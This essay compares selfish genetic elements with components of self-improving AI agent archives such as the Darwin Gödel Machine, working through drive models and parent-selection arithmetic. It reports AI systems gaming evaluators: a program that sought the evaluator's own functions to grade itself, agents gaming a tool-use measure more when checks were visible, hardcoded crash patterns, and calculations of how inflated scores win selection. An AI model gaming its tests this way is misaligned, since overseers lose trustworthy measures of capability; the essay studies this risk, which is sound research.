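# Can parts of a self-improving AI agent spread by gaming the process that selects them?

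## Agent archives and genes that promote themselves

A self-improving AI agent is a program that rewrites parts of itself to do its tasks better. Several such systems keep an agent archive, a stored collection of agent versions, and pick one version from it as a parent. The parent produces an altered copy of its own code. The system then scores the copy on a set of tests and adds it to the archive, where it may become a parent itself. A component is any part of an agent that its descendants can inherit, such as a tool, a prompt or a routine for retrying failed work.

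Designers of such a system hope that useful components will become common because the agents that carry them score well. But a component might raise its host's measured score, or the number of its host's descendants, without improving the host's capability, meaning how well it does the intended task. Similarly, some stretches of DNA become common because they bias their own inheritance, even when the organism gains nothing or is harmed. How far the comparison holds depends on how code and genes pass from parent to offspring.

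### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) breeds software-writing agents in this way. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are not feasible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests on programming tasks.

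*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides a modern agent into a foundation model and a scaffold. The foundation model is a large pretrained model, in DGM's case a language model. The scaffold is the prompts, memory, tools and control logic built around it. DGM keeps the language model frozen, so agents inherit changes only through the scaffold, a repository of Python code that the agent can edit. The first agent's scaffold was deliberately simple and had two tools, one that ran shell commands and one that could only display or overwrite whole files.

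Each cycle starts by selecting a parent. The selection rule favours agents with high scores and few working children, but even weak agents have some chance of being chosen. A model then reads the parent's code and, for a task the parent failed, the log of the attempt, the proposed fix, and the benchmark's tests and their results. It proposes one general improvement, written as a request that a software engineer could carry out. In the paper's main text, the parent analyses its own logs, but in the appendix a separate model, OpenAI's o1, does this. This model sees tests that the agent does not see while solving tasks, but Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign that agents had memorised answers.

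The parent then makes the requested change to its own code, which produces a child. The lineage of the best agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of reported faults in real Python projects, includes several such edits. One added a check that rejects a solution if it is empty or touches only test files, then tries again, up to three attempts in all. Another let the file tool display a chosen range of lines. A third replaced the command that overwrote whole files with one that replaces a single passage. Each of these is a component, and so is everything the edits left unchanged. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), which works with a successor of DGM, describes how the system applies a set of code changes to a copy of the parent. A component therefore passes to the child unless a change deliberately removes it.

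Testing happens in stages because a single run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks and costs roughly $22,000. A new agent first attempts 10 tasks. If it shows basic competence, it attempts 50 more. It attempts another 140, for a total of 200, only if it solves over 40% of the first 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive. Most scores are therefore based on 60 tasks or fewer, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are noisy.

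To enter DGM's archive, a child must also run and still be able to edit a codebase, because an agent without that ability cannot produce children of its own. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the generated agents had this ability, and DGM discarded the others. It stores each child that passes, along with its score, and repeats the cycle. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its test tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent.

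A DGM agent can rewrite its tools and its way of working, but it cannot edit how the archive is maintained or the parent selection rule, which decides which agents produce new versions. DGM also fixes the step that writes the improvement request, but its successor, described in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), makes that step part of the agent's editable code. The successor still keeps the evaluator (the tests and scoring code), the task data, the language model and, in the main experiments, parent selection out of the agent's reach, partly to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of the field, describes other recent designs that reuse evidence or search records from earlier agents but keep their outer rules for search and acceptance fixed. As an exception, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, reviewed in *Recursive Self-Improvement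 in AI* (2026), changes its evaluators alongside its agents.

### Fair inheritance and the genes that escape it

A gene is a stretch of DNA that influences how an organism develops or functions, and an allele is one version of a gene. Most animals and plants carry their chromosomes in pairs, one from each parent, so they have two copies of nearly every gene, and the two may be different alleles. Meiosis, the cell division that leads to eggs and sperm, halves the number of chromosomes, so each egg or sperm receives one copy of each gene.

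Ordinarily, each of the two alleles has a 50% chance of reaching a given offspring. Luck aside, an allele that cannot exceed that chance becomes common only if organisms that carry it leave more offspring than organisms that lack it, so selection favors alleles that help the organism reproduce.

A selfish genetic element is a stretch of DNA that increases its own transmission even when this harms the organism or does nothing to help it. When such an element reaches more than its fair share of offspring, biologists call the effect drive and the element a driver. Clark and Akera (2021), in *Unravelling the mystery of female meiotic drive*, sort the known methods into three strategies.

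- Interference means harming competitors. In the males of some species a driver sabotages sperm that do not carry it, although the same male produced them.
- Overreplication means copying oneself more often than the rest of the genome. Transposable elements, which can insert new copies of themselves elsewhere in the DNA, do this.
- Gonotaxis means moving toward the cells that become offspring. Female meiosis yields one egg, and the remaining chromosomes end up in small cells called polar bodies, which usually disintegrate. In crosses between certain mouse strains, the chromosome with the larger attachment site for the cell's sorting machinery faced the egg side 62% of the time.

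Drivers often harm the organism, but Clark and Akera note that they can also be neutral or even beneficial. Biased transmission makes something a driver, whether or not it does harm. Similarly, a component that spreads by gaming a score might still help the agent do its tasks.

The comparison is difficult to apply to DGM. A DGM child has one parent and receives a copy of everything the edit did not change. There is no draw between two alleles for a component to bias, because the component already goes to nearly all of its host's children. An archive like this, where each agent has a single parent and takes no components from other lineages, is clonal. (A lineage is an agent together with its ancestors or its descendants in the archive.) In a clonal archive, a component can gain an advantage only if its host has more children or if the component survives edits that would have deleted it. In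 other archives, it can also spread to agents outside its lineage.

### Four routes to spreading without adding capability

The most obvious way for a component to spread is to raise its host's measured score. Parent selection favours high scorers, so a higher score gives the host more children, and they inherit the component. Selection works the same way whether the higher score comes from real skill, as intended, or from an evaluator exploit, a change that raises the measured score without doing the task better. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one program with an inflated score can dominate parent selection and spread its strategy through the population. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a case in which researchers were evolving an archive of prompts to probe another model's safety. The prompts came to fool the scoring model as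 well, and the archive filled with entries that did not work on their target.

A component could also bias parent selection directly, by changing the rule so that agents with that component reproduce more often. DGM prevents this by not letting agents change the rule. In a side experiment with hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues let agents rewrite the rule, which began as a random draw. The most recently added agent's version determined the next parents. In every run, agents replaced the random draw within a few rounds with rules that balanced scores against the value of exploring neglected agents. None of the rules that the paper describes favoured its own carriers by name, but some included a bonus for recency. If that bonus goes to recently added agents, it favours the agent whose version of the rule is in use, whether or not anyone intended it to.

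DGM's check on children can protect a component from deletion, whether or not the component is useful. If the agent's file-editing tool depends on a component, a child that deletes that component can no longer edit files, so it fails the check and never enters the archive, while siblings that kept the component do. This is an inference from the system's rules, and no one has measured the effect in DGM's archive.

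Notes might also protect a component from removal. Without being told to, hyperagents created a memory file recording which generations had done best and what to combine next, and later generations consulted it when deciding what to change. A favorable note about a component would presumably make them less likely to remove it. Zhang and colleagues examined what the notes contained but did not test whether any note kept a component in place. Resistance to removal remains the most speculative of the four routes.

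The evidence is firmer for transfer between lineages, in which a component is copied into agents that did not inherit it, at least for useful components. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) built a system that selects two parents at a time and gives each the code changes, task logs and test outcomes of both. They traced nine important tool changes through their archive and through a DGM-style archive of comparable size. The best agent in the sharing system had eight of the nine and drew on 17 distinct ancestors, compared with five changes and 9 ancestors for the best DGM-style agent. The DGM-style archive contained the other four tools, but only in branches that never led to its best agent.

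Weng and colleagues treat this as an argument for sharing, and as far as performance goes it is a good one. But the model that reads the shared record adopts whatever seems to have worked, judging partly by test outcomes, so an exploit with impressive results could spread the same way as a real improvement. Something similar could happen with hyperagents, since the editing agent can read the whole archive and could copy code from any lineage in it.

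A component can also become common without contributing to its own spread, because it is part of a successful agent. Geneticists call this hitchhiking. In DGM's main run, the agent that gained the tool for replacing passages in files became the ancestor of a burst of later innovations, and anything else in its code could have spread with it. Finding a useless component in most of an archive therefore does not prove that it spread by any of the four routes.

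### Accidental and written exploits

A component such as a retry routine can spread this way without having aims or plans. Calling DNA "selfish" likewise only describes how it is transmitted. The exploit may arise by accident, as a side effect of an edit made for another reason, and selection then retains it because the agents containing it score well. Or the language model that edits the code may write the exploit after seeing the evaluator or guessing how it works. In natural evolution, exploits arise only by accident, because mutations occur without any information about what selection will favour.

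Some cases look more accidental than others. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports on programs meant to decide which parts of a language model's working memory to keep. One of them did no real work but scored well because the evaluator never checked that the output had the required size. A careless edit could easily produce such a program. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes a case that is much harder to read as an accident. A program written by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to schedule data transfers in the cloud searched for the evaluator's own functions while it was running and tried to use them to grade its options.

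The two origins call for different evidence. To show that a model wrote an exploit, one would examine the text of the edit and the model's reasoning, or vary what the model can see. A side experiment with DGM provides a hint of the last kind. Agents gamed a measure of invented tool use, and Zhang and colleagues found that they did so more often when the checking functions were visible during self-modification. If every exploit were a blind accident, hiding those functions should have made no difference. They give no counts, though, so the size of the effect is unknown.

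Showing that selection spread an exploit requires records of descent. A high count is not enough, because a model that writes the same trick independently in ten lineages produces the same count as one trick inherited ten times. In the worst run that *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) describes, the 69 best distinct programs all used the same exploit, which the paper attributes to selection. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), run on security tasks, repeatedly produced child agents that had hardcoded the pattern of crashes in the search tasks. Those children could have inherited the trick, or the model could have repeatedly generated it anew. DGM's archive could be used to tell which, because it preserves a traceable lineage of every change, according to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*.

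## Population genetics of genes that bias their own inheritance

Population genetics is the mathematics of how gene frequencies change from one generation to the next. For a driver, a gene that biases its own inheritance, it predicts whether the gene will spread, how common it will become and how much harm it will do. It also suggests why drivers have not taken over most genomes. The predictions depend mainly on how strongly the gene biases its inheritance and how much it reduces its carriers' survival or reproduction.

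### When a driver spreads

Suppose a gene has two alleles, a driver D and an ordinary allele d. An animal with one copy of each passes D to a fraction k of its offspring, where k = 0.5 is fair inheritance. Two copies of D lower an animal's fitness, its expected number of offspring, by a fraction s. One copy lowers it by hs, where h runs from 0 (one copy does no harm) to 1 (one copy does as much harm as two).

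While D is rare, almost every copy is in an animal that has only one, because two carriers seldom mate. In a population of constant size an ordinary animal leaves two offspring on average, since every offspring has two parents. A carrier leaves 2(1 − hs), and a fraction k of them inherit D. One copy in this generation therefore becomes 2k(1 − hs) copies in the next, and D increases when

2k(1 − hs) > 1.

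Under fair inheritance 2k equals 1, so any reduction in carriers' fitness makes the allele decline. At k = 0.95 the left side is 1.9(1 − hs), which exceeds 1 when hs is below 1 − 1/1.9, or about 47%. A driver this strong can spread even if it reduces its carriers' number of offspring by almost half. *Evolutionary robustness of killer meiotic drives* (Madgwick and Wolf, 2021) uses an equivalent condition and traces its simplest form to a 1971 book by the biologist Egbert Leigh.

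If killing half of a male's sperm also halved his offspring, hs would be 0.5, the left side of the condition could not exceed 1, and a sperm-killing driver would have no advantage. Such drivers have an advantage because males usually make more sperm than they need. *Ancient gene drives* (Price, Verspoor and Wedell, 2019) describes a fruit fly in which males with a driver produce less sperm than other males but still enough to keep female fertility high.

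Most drivers act in only one sex, which weakens them. If D reaches 95% of a male's offspring but only the usual 50% of a female's, the average k is 0.725, and the largest fitness loss D can cause and still spread falls from 47% to 31%.

Whether a driver can spread depends as much on which carriers it harms as on how severe the harm is. A rare driver almost never occurs in two copies, so harm that appears only in two-copy carriers does nothing to stop it at first. *Modeling the Evolution of Female Meiotic Drive in Maize* models a driver that can reduce seed viability, pollen viability and survival to flowering. When these harms were drawn at random, the driver could invade in about 6% of cases. When a single copy did no harm, it always invaded, but it completely displaced the ordinary chromosome in only about 1.5% of cases. When a single copy did as much harm as two, it could rarely invade.

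### How common a lethal driver becomes

Suppose now that D acts in both sexes, does no harm in a single copy and kills every animal with two. Let p be the frequency of D among the eggs and sperm that form the next generation. If mating is random, a fraction p² of zygotes (fertilised eggs) receive two copies and die. A fraction 2p(1 − p) receive one copy and survive, and the rest receive none. Only the one-copy survivors can pass D on, and they pass it on with probability k, so its frequency in the next generation is

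p′ = 2p(1 − p)k / (1 − p²) = 2kp / (1 + p).

The frequency stops changing when 1 + p = 2k, or p = 2k − 1. At k = 0.95, p is 0.9, and 0.9², or 81%, of zygotes die. Starting at 1%, D passes 50% in the eighth generation and reaches 79% in the tenth.

| Transmission, k | Highest one-copy cost at which a rare driver spreads | Settled frequency if two copies kill and one is harmless | Zygotes that die |
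|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 17% | 0.20 | 4% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 0.50 | 25% |
| 0.95 | 47% | 0.90 | 81% |

The equation tracks proportions, not population size. When 81% of zygotes die, a pair must produce about eleven to replace itself, so a species with small broods would die out before the frequency settled.

A less harmful driver can become even more common. Veller (2022), in *Mendel's First Law*, gives the more general result that a driver that harms only two-copy carriers settles at a frequency of (2k − 1)/s if s is greater than 2k − 1. If s is smaller, D displaces d entirely. At k = 0.95, a driver that halves the fitness of two-copy carriers therefore spreads until every animal has two copies and half the fitness. No ordinary chromosome remains for it to drive against, so breeding within the population no longer reveals any bias. Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026), in *The evolutionary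 genomics of meiotic drive*, use the term "cryptic" for such drivers and for those that suppressors have silenced, and expect that many remain undiscovered.

The lethal driver does less harm if it biases inheritance only in males. With k = 0.95 in males and 0.5 in females, 28% of zygotes die and about 77% of surviving adults carry one copy. This case resembles the mouse t-haplotype, which reaches 90% to 100% of a male carrier's offspring and is often lethal in two copies. Yet Presgraves and colleagues report that at most about 30% of mice in a population carry it. The simple model gets the direction right but overestimates the frequency, and *Novel stressors and trait variation determine X-linked meiotic drive frequency* acknowledges that biologists do not fully understand why drivers persist at intermediate frequencies.

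### Leigh's parliament of genes

If a gene can spread while killing most zygotes, it is puzzling that organisms work as well as they do. Leigh offered an answer in his 1971 book, comparing the genome to a parliament. A selfish genetic element lowers the fitness of most other genes in the same organism, so they have a common interest in suppressing it, and they will probably prevail because they are far more numerous. Scott and West (2019) recount in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* that Leigh supported the argument by showing mathematically how selection could favour a suppressor of a gene that skews the sex ratio.

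In this metaphor, a "common interest" means that a mutation in almost any other gene will leave more copies of itself if it blocks the driver. The genes do not need to coordinate. Their number matters because each is another place where such a mutation could occur.

A suppressor can gain a lot by acting against the lethal driver. When D has settled at a frequency of 0.9, a one-copy parent passes it to 95% of its zygotes, and 90% of those receive a second D from the other parent and die. Only 14.5% of the parent's zygotes survive. If a suppressor restores fair inheritance in this parent, D reaches only half of the zygotes, and 55% survive. A suppressor on another chromosome still goes to half of the offspring, but almost four times as many of them survive.

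### Linked and unlinked genes

Not every gene gains from suppression. Genes on different chromosomes enter eggs and sperm independently, but genes close together on one chromosome usually enter together, and geneticists call them linked. During meiosis, the two chromosomes of a pair exchange segments. This crossing over separates distant genes on a chromosome more often than close ones. The recombination fraction, r, measures how often two genes separate, from 0 for genes that never do to 0.5 for unlinked genes.

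A gene right next to D is present in nearly every offspring that inherits D, so it shares D's gain. A gene in the same position on the other chromosome of the pair becomes less common when D spreads. A gene on an unrelated chromosome passes to the usual half of the offspring either way, so it gains only if more of them survive. The following arithmetic is for 100 zygotes of a one-copy parent in the lethal example.

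| Gene in a one-copy parent | Surviving offspring that inherit it, driver active | Surviving offspring that inherit it, driver suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| D, or a gene tightly linked to it | 9.5 | 5 |
| A gene at the same place on the d chromosome | 5 | 50 |
| One allele on an unrelated chromosome | 7.25 | 27.5 |

Selection therefore favours mutations next to D that make it drive harder. Hartl (1975), in *Modifier theory of meiotic drive*, found this for drivers that are lethal in two copies. Suppressors always increased when rare, but enhancers increased only if they were tightly linked to the driver and disappeared if loosely linked. In 1985 Ilan Eshel showed more generally that selection on unlinked genes always pushes inheritance back toward fairness.

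The table also shows why the strongest resistance may come from genes close to the drive gene. Selection favors a suppressor next to d more than one on an unrelated chromosome, because the nearby suppressor tends to be inherited with the harmless allele. Veller compared the two for a driver with a small bias (k = 0.525) that reduces the fitness of two-copy carriers by 10%. By Veller's formulas, a new suppressor mutation has about a 2.5% chance of becoming established if it arises next to the drive gene, averaged over the two chromosomes on which it could arise, but only about a 0.25% chance if it is unlinked.

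Unlinked genes can still supply most of the suppressors because there are so many of them. In a simplified genome with equal chromosomes and no crossing over, Veller found that they supply the majority when the number of chromosome pairs exceeds 1 + 1/(2δ), where δ = 2k − 1 is the strength of the bias. For the weak driver this means more than 11 pairs, while for one with k = 0.95, two pairs are enough. If suppression itself reduces fitness, unlinked genes must be more numerous to supply the majority, because they gain less from suppression and the fitness loss cancels their advantage first. Leigh's majority therefore explains well why strong drivers meet resistance, but the few genes near a weak driver may do more to suppress it.

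### Scott and West's model of suppression

Leigh's argument leaves open whether suppression comes soon enough and whether selfish elements could evolve to avoid it. Scott and West modelled both questions for what they call trait distorters, genes that spread by shifting a trait away from the value best for the organism. An example is a gene on the X chromosome that makes a father produce mostly daughters.

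In the basic model, a large population mates at random. The distorter needs only one copy to act, lowers its carrier's fitness by a fraction c, and passes to a fraction (1 + t)/2 of the carrier's offspring. It spreads when rare if (1 + t)(1 − c) > 1, which is the earlier condition in different symbols. Stronger distortion raises both t and c. The suppressor is an unlinked gene that switches the distorter off completely. It acts only in animals that carry the distorter, and it lowers their fitness by a fixed amount, however strong the distorter is.

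The first result is that a distorter can persist indefinitely only if it reduces fitness less than suppressing it would. A suppressor spreads when it does less harm than the distortion it prevents, so suppressors spread against strong distorters but not weak ones. Once suppressed, a distorter no longer gains anything and declines to zero. Stronger distorters also generally disappear sooner. In one worked example, suppression reduces fitness by 15%, so a distorter that reduces it by 14% would remain indefinitely. Scott and West expect the real reduction from suppression to be much smaller, because cells can destroy a gene's RNA message before making any protein from it.

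Selection tends to make distorters stronger, even though weaker ones are more likely to escape suppression. A mutant that distorts slightly more reaches more offspring than its predecessor and replaces it, as long as the extra transmission outweighs the extra loss of fitness. A rare mutant gains no advantage from being less likely to provoke a suppressor later. Distorters therefore tend to strengthen until selection favors suppressors, unless suppressors reduce fitness too much to be favored even then.

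The third result concerns coalitions. Several genes may gain from the same distortion because they pass to offspring in the same way. Leigh called such a group a cabal and the rest of the genome the commonwealth. Let θ be the cabal's share of the genome. New distorters arise within the cabal, at a rate proportional to θ, and suppressors arise elsewhere, at a rate proportional to 1 − θ. The share of time during which a distorter goes unsuppressed is then roughly

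θ/(1 − θ) × (rate of distorter mutations per gene) / (rate of suppressor mutations per gene).

Multiplying this by the strength of a distorter gives the average distortion. The average does not depend on the general mutation rate. It does not depend on genome size either, since a larger genome produces more distorters and more suppressors in the same proportion. Scott and West estimate θ at about 0.001 for the Y chromosome of a fruit fly. For human females, the X chromosomes together with the genes outside the nucleus make up about 0.04, and at equal mutation rates a cabal of that size would produce about 4% of the distortion it would produce unopposed. For cabals approaching half the genome, several distorters are often present at once, and details such as genome size and how the distorters interact begin to affect the average.

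The result depends on the two mutation rates being similar. If suppressors arose a tenth as often as distorters, the 4% would become about 40%. Being in the majority helps only if mutations in the majority can produce suppressors.

The model also leaves out drivers such as sperm killers, which can gain from their bias without distorting any trait. Madgwick and Wolf found that the majority does not always win against these drivers. They modelled a driver that makes a poison, which spreads to neighbouring cells, and an antidote, which stays in the cell that made it. If an unlinked suppressor switches off both in a sperm cell, that cell loses its antidote while neighbours without the suppressor may still be making poison, which would kill the cell and the suppressor with it.

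Whether a suppressor spreads depends on when the driver acts. If the driver makes its poison before meiosis, all the parent's genes are still in the same cell, so an unlinked suppressor can always act on it and always spreads. If the poison acts among the finished sperm or spores, a suppressor that removes only the poison spreads, but one that removes both poison and antidote never does. Drivers that act between the two divisions of meiosis are the hardest to suppress, because even a suppressor of the poison alone sometimes fails to spread. In the model, a mutation of the drive gene that keeps the antidote but loses the poison works against all of these drivers, provided the mutation doesn't reduce fitness.

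### Recombination, one-parent inheritance and bottlenecks

Suppressors usually respond to a particular driver. Some features of inheritance make drive harder in general, without any gene having to recognise the driver.

Recombination, the mixing of genes from different parents into one descendant, is one of these features. Many sperm killers consist of a killer gene and a target on the same chromosome. Sperm with the sensitive version of the target die, and the killer's chromosome carries an insensitive version. According to *Hybrid Sterility, Genetic Conflict and Complex Speciation*, crossing over between the killer gene and the target can join the killer to a sensitive target, producing a "suicide" combination. Suppose that a fraction r of sperm are recombinant and that every sperm with a sensitive target dies. Before the killing, (1 − r)/2 of the sperm carry the killer with the insensitive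 target, and r/2 carry the insensitive target without the killer. Only these sperm survive, so the killer's share of the survivors is 1 − r.

In other words, k = 1 − r, so a killer that separates from its protection 5% of the time has k = 0.95, and one unlinked to its protection has k = 0.5, which is no advantage. Haig and Grafen (1991), in *Genetic scrambling as a defence against meiotic drive*, used this in an argument about why recombination exists. If new drive systems keep arising, selection should favour genes that increase crossing over, because breaking up the systems reduces the harm they do to organisms. Brandvain and Coop (2011), in *Scrambling eggs*, connected drive in females to the difference in recombination rates between the sexes.

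More recombination does not protect against every kind of drive. A driver can escape scrambling if a stretch of its chromosome is reversed (an inversion), which prevents crossing over with the ordinary chromosome, or if a single gene provides both poison and antidote. Haig (2010), in *Games in tetrads*, adds that some drivers can exploit crossing over. Crossing over affects whether two alleles separate at the first or second division of meiosis, and some genes can gain by attacking the cells from which they separated at a particular division.

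A cell contains many mitochondria, which release energy from food and have their own small genomes. A mitochondrion that copies itself faster than the others can replace them in the cell, even if it makes energy poorly. In most species, offspring inherit mitochondria from only one parent, usually the mother. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) describes the common explanation that inheritance from one parent gives all the mitochondria in a cell the same genome, which removes the competition between them.

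Suppose a selfish mitochondrion reduces its host's number of offspring by a fraction c and takes over any cell in which it meets another type. If both parents contribute mitochondria, all of a carrier's offspring inherit it whatever the carrier's sex, so when rare it multiplies by 2(1 − c) each generation and spreads if c is below one half. If only mothers contribute mitochondria, male carriers pass on no copies, so the factor falls to 1 − c and the selfish type declines whenever c is above zero.

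Ågren and Clark note that this explanation for one-parent inheritance is still widely held but that other researchers have challenged it. One-parent inheritance also creates its own conflict. Because sons do not pass on mitochondrial genes, selection can favour one that harms males, and in some plants mitochondrial mutations prevent the production of working pollen. Hastings (1994), in *Selfish DNA as method of pest control*, treats one-parent and Mendelian inheritance as the rules that keep most genes under control, though a few notable genes escape each.

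A third protection is the single-cell bottleneck, which means that most animals and plants begin life as one cell. All the cells of the body therefore start with the same nuclear genes. A mutation that makes some cells multiply in a way that harms the body may spread within that body, but it can reach the next generation only through an egg or sperm. The resulting offspring has the mutation in every cell and suffers its full harm. If offspring instead budded off from a mixed clump of cells, some mutant cells could be passed on with healthy ones and live off them generation after generation.

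Bottlenecks work by sorting variants into different individuals. If 10% of a parent's mitochondria are selfish and each offspring inherits thousands of mitochondria at random, nearly all offspring start with about 10%, and selection among them has little to act on. If each offspring's mitochondria instead descend from a single one, a tenth of the offspring have only selfish mitochondria and the rest have none, so selection can remove the affected offspring. A bottleneck does not prevent new selfish mutations, and it offers little protection against a driver that biases egg or sperm formation.

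### Why costly selfish DNA needs mixing

In 1982 the geneticist Donal Hickey argued that selfish DNA harmful to its carrier depends on sex to spread, much like a sexually transmitted parasite. For example, when an egg and a sperm fuse, a transposable element from one parent can copy itself into chromosomes from the other. In the extreme case, all of the carrier's offspring inherit the element (k = 1), and it can spread as long as it reduces the carrier's fitness by less than half.

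In an asexual population, as in a clonal archive, genomes from different lineages do not combine. An element may make a hundred copies of itself within one genome, but all of them stay in the same line of descent. If that line leaves a fraction c fewer offspring than others, the element's share of the population shrinks by the same proportion. *The struggle for life of the genome's selfish architects* describes the model's prediction that an element could invade the genome of an asexual individual but not the genomes of other lineages. A species that already had such elements when it became asexual would tend to lose them or their activity, or go extinct from the fitness load they impose.

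Besides sex, *The new biology* names horizontal gene transfer, in which DNA passes between organisms other than from parent to offspring, as a way for selfish DNA to reach other lineages. As long as organisms do not exchange DNA, selection should favour elements that limit their own copying. *Birth, School, Work, Death, and Resurrection* explains that recombination also helps established elements by separating a parent element from copies that landed in harmful places. Sexual mixing therefore lets selfish DNA into new lineages, but it also works against some drivers by separating their parts and against others by bringing them together with suppressors.

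Inbreeding falls between sexual mixing and clonal descent. In a plant that fertilises itself, most chromosomes a transposable element encounters already carry it, so it has few new ones to enter. In *How does selfing affect the dynamics of selfish transposable elements?*, Boutin, Le Rouzic and Capy (2012) simulated populations with different rates of self-fertilisation and found that the chance of invasion fell as the rate rose. *Diverse mating phenotypes impact the spread of wtf meiotic drivers* reports a similar result from yeast experiments, in which a driver spread faster in a population that mated at random than in an inbreeding one.

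The rule that selfish elements need outcrossing has two qualifications. First, Ågren and Clark point out that populations that turn to self-fertilisation tend to have a smaller effective size, which weakens selection relative to chance, so harmful elements might still accumulate. Second, researchers have recently found poison-and-antidote elements in species that do not always mate with others. *A toxin-antidote selfish element increases fitness of its host* describes these discoveries as a challenge to the rule, but the element it studied benefits its host. Hickey's argument applies to elements that harm their host, and one that raises fitness can spread in any population, including an asexual one.

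### Gene-level and multilevel descriptions

Biologists disagree about how to describe genes that bias their own inheritance. In the gene's-eye view, which George Williams and Richard Dawkins popularized, selection ultimately acts on genes, because they pass from parent to offspring while organisms die. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* defends talk of what genes "want" as a shorthand, as long as it can be translated back into changes in frequency. In those terms, a driver is a gene that leaves more copies than its alternatives.

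Supporters of multilevel selection describe the same event as competition between genes within an organism, opposed by competition between organisms. *Multilevel Selection Theory and Major Evolutionary Transitions* (2007) describes organisms as groups, with selection between them having mostly, but never completely, overcome selection within them. In this view, a driver outcompetes other genes within its carriers, but organisms without it outcompete those carriers. The single-cell bottleneck fits this account especially well because it reduces differences within bodies and increases differences between them.

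The gene-level and multilevel accounts give the same growth rate for a driver. Suppose k = 0.95 and the one-copy cost is 30%. On the gene-level account, each copy leaves 1.9 × 0.7 = 1.33 copies while D is rare. On the multilevel account, D's share within a carrier rises from 50% to 95% (a factor of 1.9), and carriers leave 30% fewer offspring than other animals (a factor of 0.7). Either way, D grows by a third per generation. The dispute is about which process to call the cause. It can influence what a researcher measures, but it doesn't change the predictions above. An account that counted only organisms' offspring would include the factor of 0.7 but omit the 1.9, so it would wrongly predict that the driver dies out.

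## Applying the genetic theory to an archive of programs

In the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), how far a component spreads depends mostly on how often the system picks its host as a parent. DGM picks parents with a short formula, which lets us calculate what a component gains by inflating its host's score, breaking some of the host's children or resisting deletion.

### What an inflated score is worth

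In the appendix to their paper on DGM, Zhang and colleagues give each agent a weight:

weight = 1/(1 + exp(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + functioning children)

The score runs from 0 to 1. A functioning child is one that can still edit code. The first factor rises with the score along an S-shaped curve, fastest around 0.5. The second factor cuts an agent's weight to half its original value after one functioning child and to a fifth after four. An agent's chance of winning a draw equals its weight divided by the total weight of all eligible agents. On SWE-bench, the system makes two draws per round, and one agent can win both.

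The following figures are calculated from this formula; Zhang and colleagues do not report them. If ten childless agents all truly solve 40% of their tasks, each has a weight of 0.269 and is chosen in 10% of draws. If an exploit raises one agent's measured score to 0.60, its weight rises to 0.731 and it is chosen in 23% of draws, although it is no more capable than the other nine.

If the exploit raises an agent's score to exactly 1.00, the agent never wins a draw. According to the paper's main text, every agent has some chance of selection, but the formula in the appendix excludes perfect scorers. This happens to keep the crudest exploit, one that passes every test, from spreading to descendants. An agent whose exploit leaves one failure in 60 tasks is not excluded and wins 29% of the draws. The best agent on SWE-bench scored only 50%, so the exclusion probably never applied there.

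The same inflation also produces a much smaller gain in an archive of strong agents, because the curve flattens at high scores. This is not true of every selection rule. A documentation page for the hyperagents code, *evolution loop*, describes an option that replaces the fixed midpoint of 0.5 with the mean of the three highest scores in the archive. The table compares the two rules for ten childless agents, one of which has an inflated score.

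| True score of all ten | Inflated score of one | Its share of draws, midpoint 0.5 | Its share of draws, moving midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 39% | 21% |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 23% | 21% |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 11% | 21% |
| 0.40 | 0.98 | 29% | 47% |

With the fixed midpoint, exploits give the largest advantage early in a run, when scores are low, and almost none once honest agents score 0.70. With the moving midpoint, an exploit worth 20 points gives the same advantage throughout the run. Inflating the score by much more gives an even larger advantage, because it raises the midpoint and moves honest agents down the steep part of the curve.

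Luck can also raise a score. If an agent has a 40% chance of passing each of 60 independent tasks, its measured score will typically be off by about six percentage points. An agent that scores 0.46 by luck has a weight about 50% larger than one that scores 0.40. But its children inherit only its exploits, not its luck, because they take the tests afresh. Over several generations, a modest exploit can therefore matter more than a large stroke of luck.

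### Large families and broken children

The penalty for having children applies to each agent, not to its lineage. Suppose a parent has four functioning children, all with the parent's score and none with children of their own. The parent keeps a fifth of its original weight, but each child has full weight, so the family has 4.2 times the weight of one childless agent. If the same five agents instead formed a chain, with one child each until the last, they would have 3 times the weight. The penalty stops the system from returning endlessly to one parent, but it does not stop a large family from growing faster than a small one. The moving-midpoint option also has a version with a child penalty, which is weaker at first, leaving a parent of four with 88% of its weight and a parent of eight with 37%.

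This helps whatever components arose early, useful or not. Pólya's urn, a standard probability model, gives an idea of how far they can spread by luck alone. An urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The final share of red balls is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so red has a one-in-ten chance of ending above 90%. Two equally good founding lineages in an archive behave similarly, although DGM's child penalty evens out their growth somewhat. A component that does nothing can therefore end up in most of the archive because its lineage happened to grow larger.

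*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible hitchhiker in a related archive. Many of the agents wrote their latest changes into a patch file, usually under the same name. When their descendants did the same, the new patches recorded changes to the older patch file, and over generations the files came to contain edits of edits of edits. Wang and colleagues suggest that such records could help later agents see how one modification affects the next, but they did not test this.

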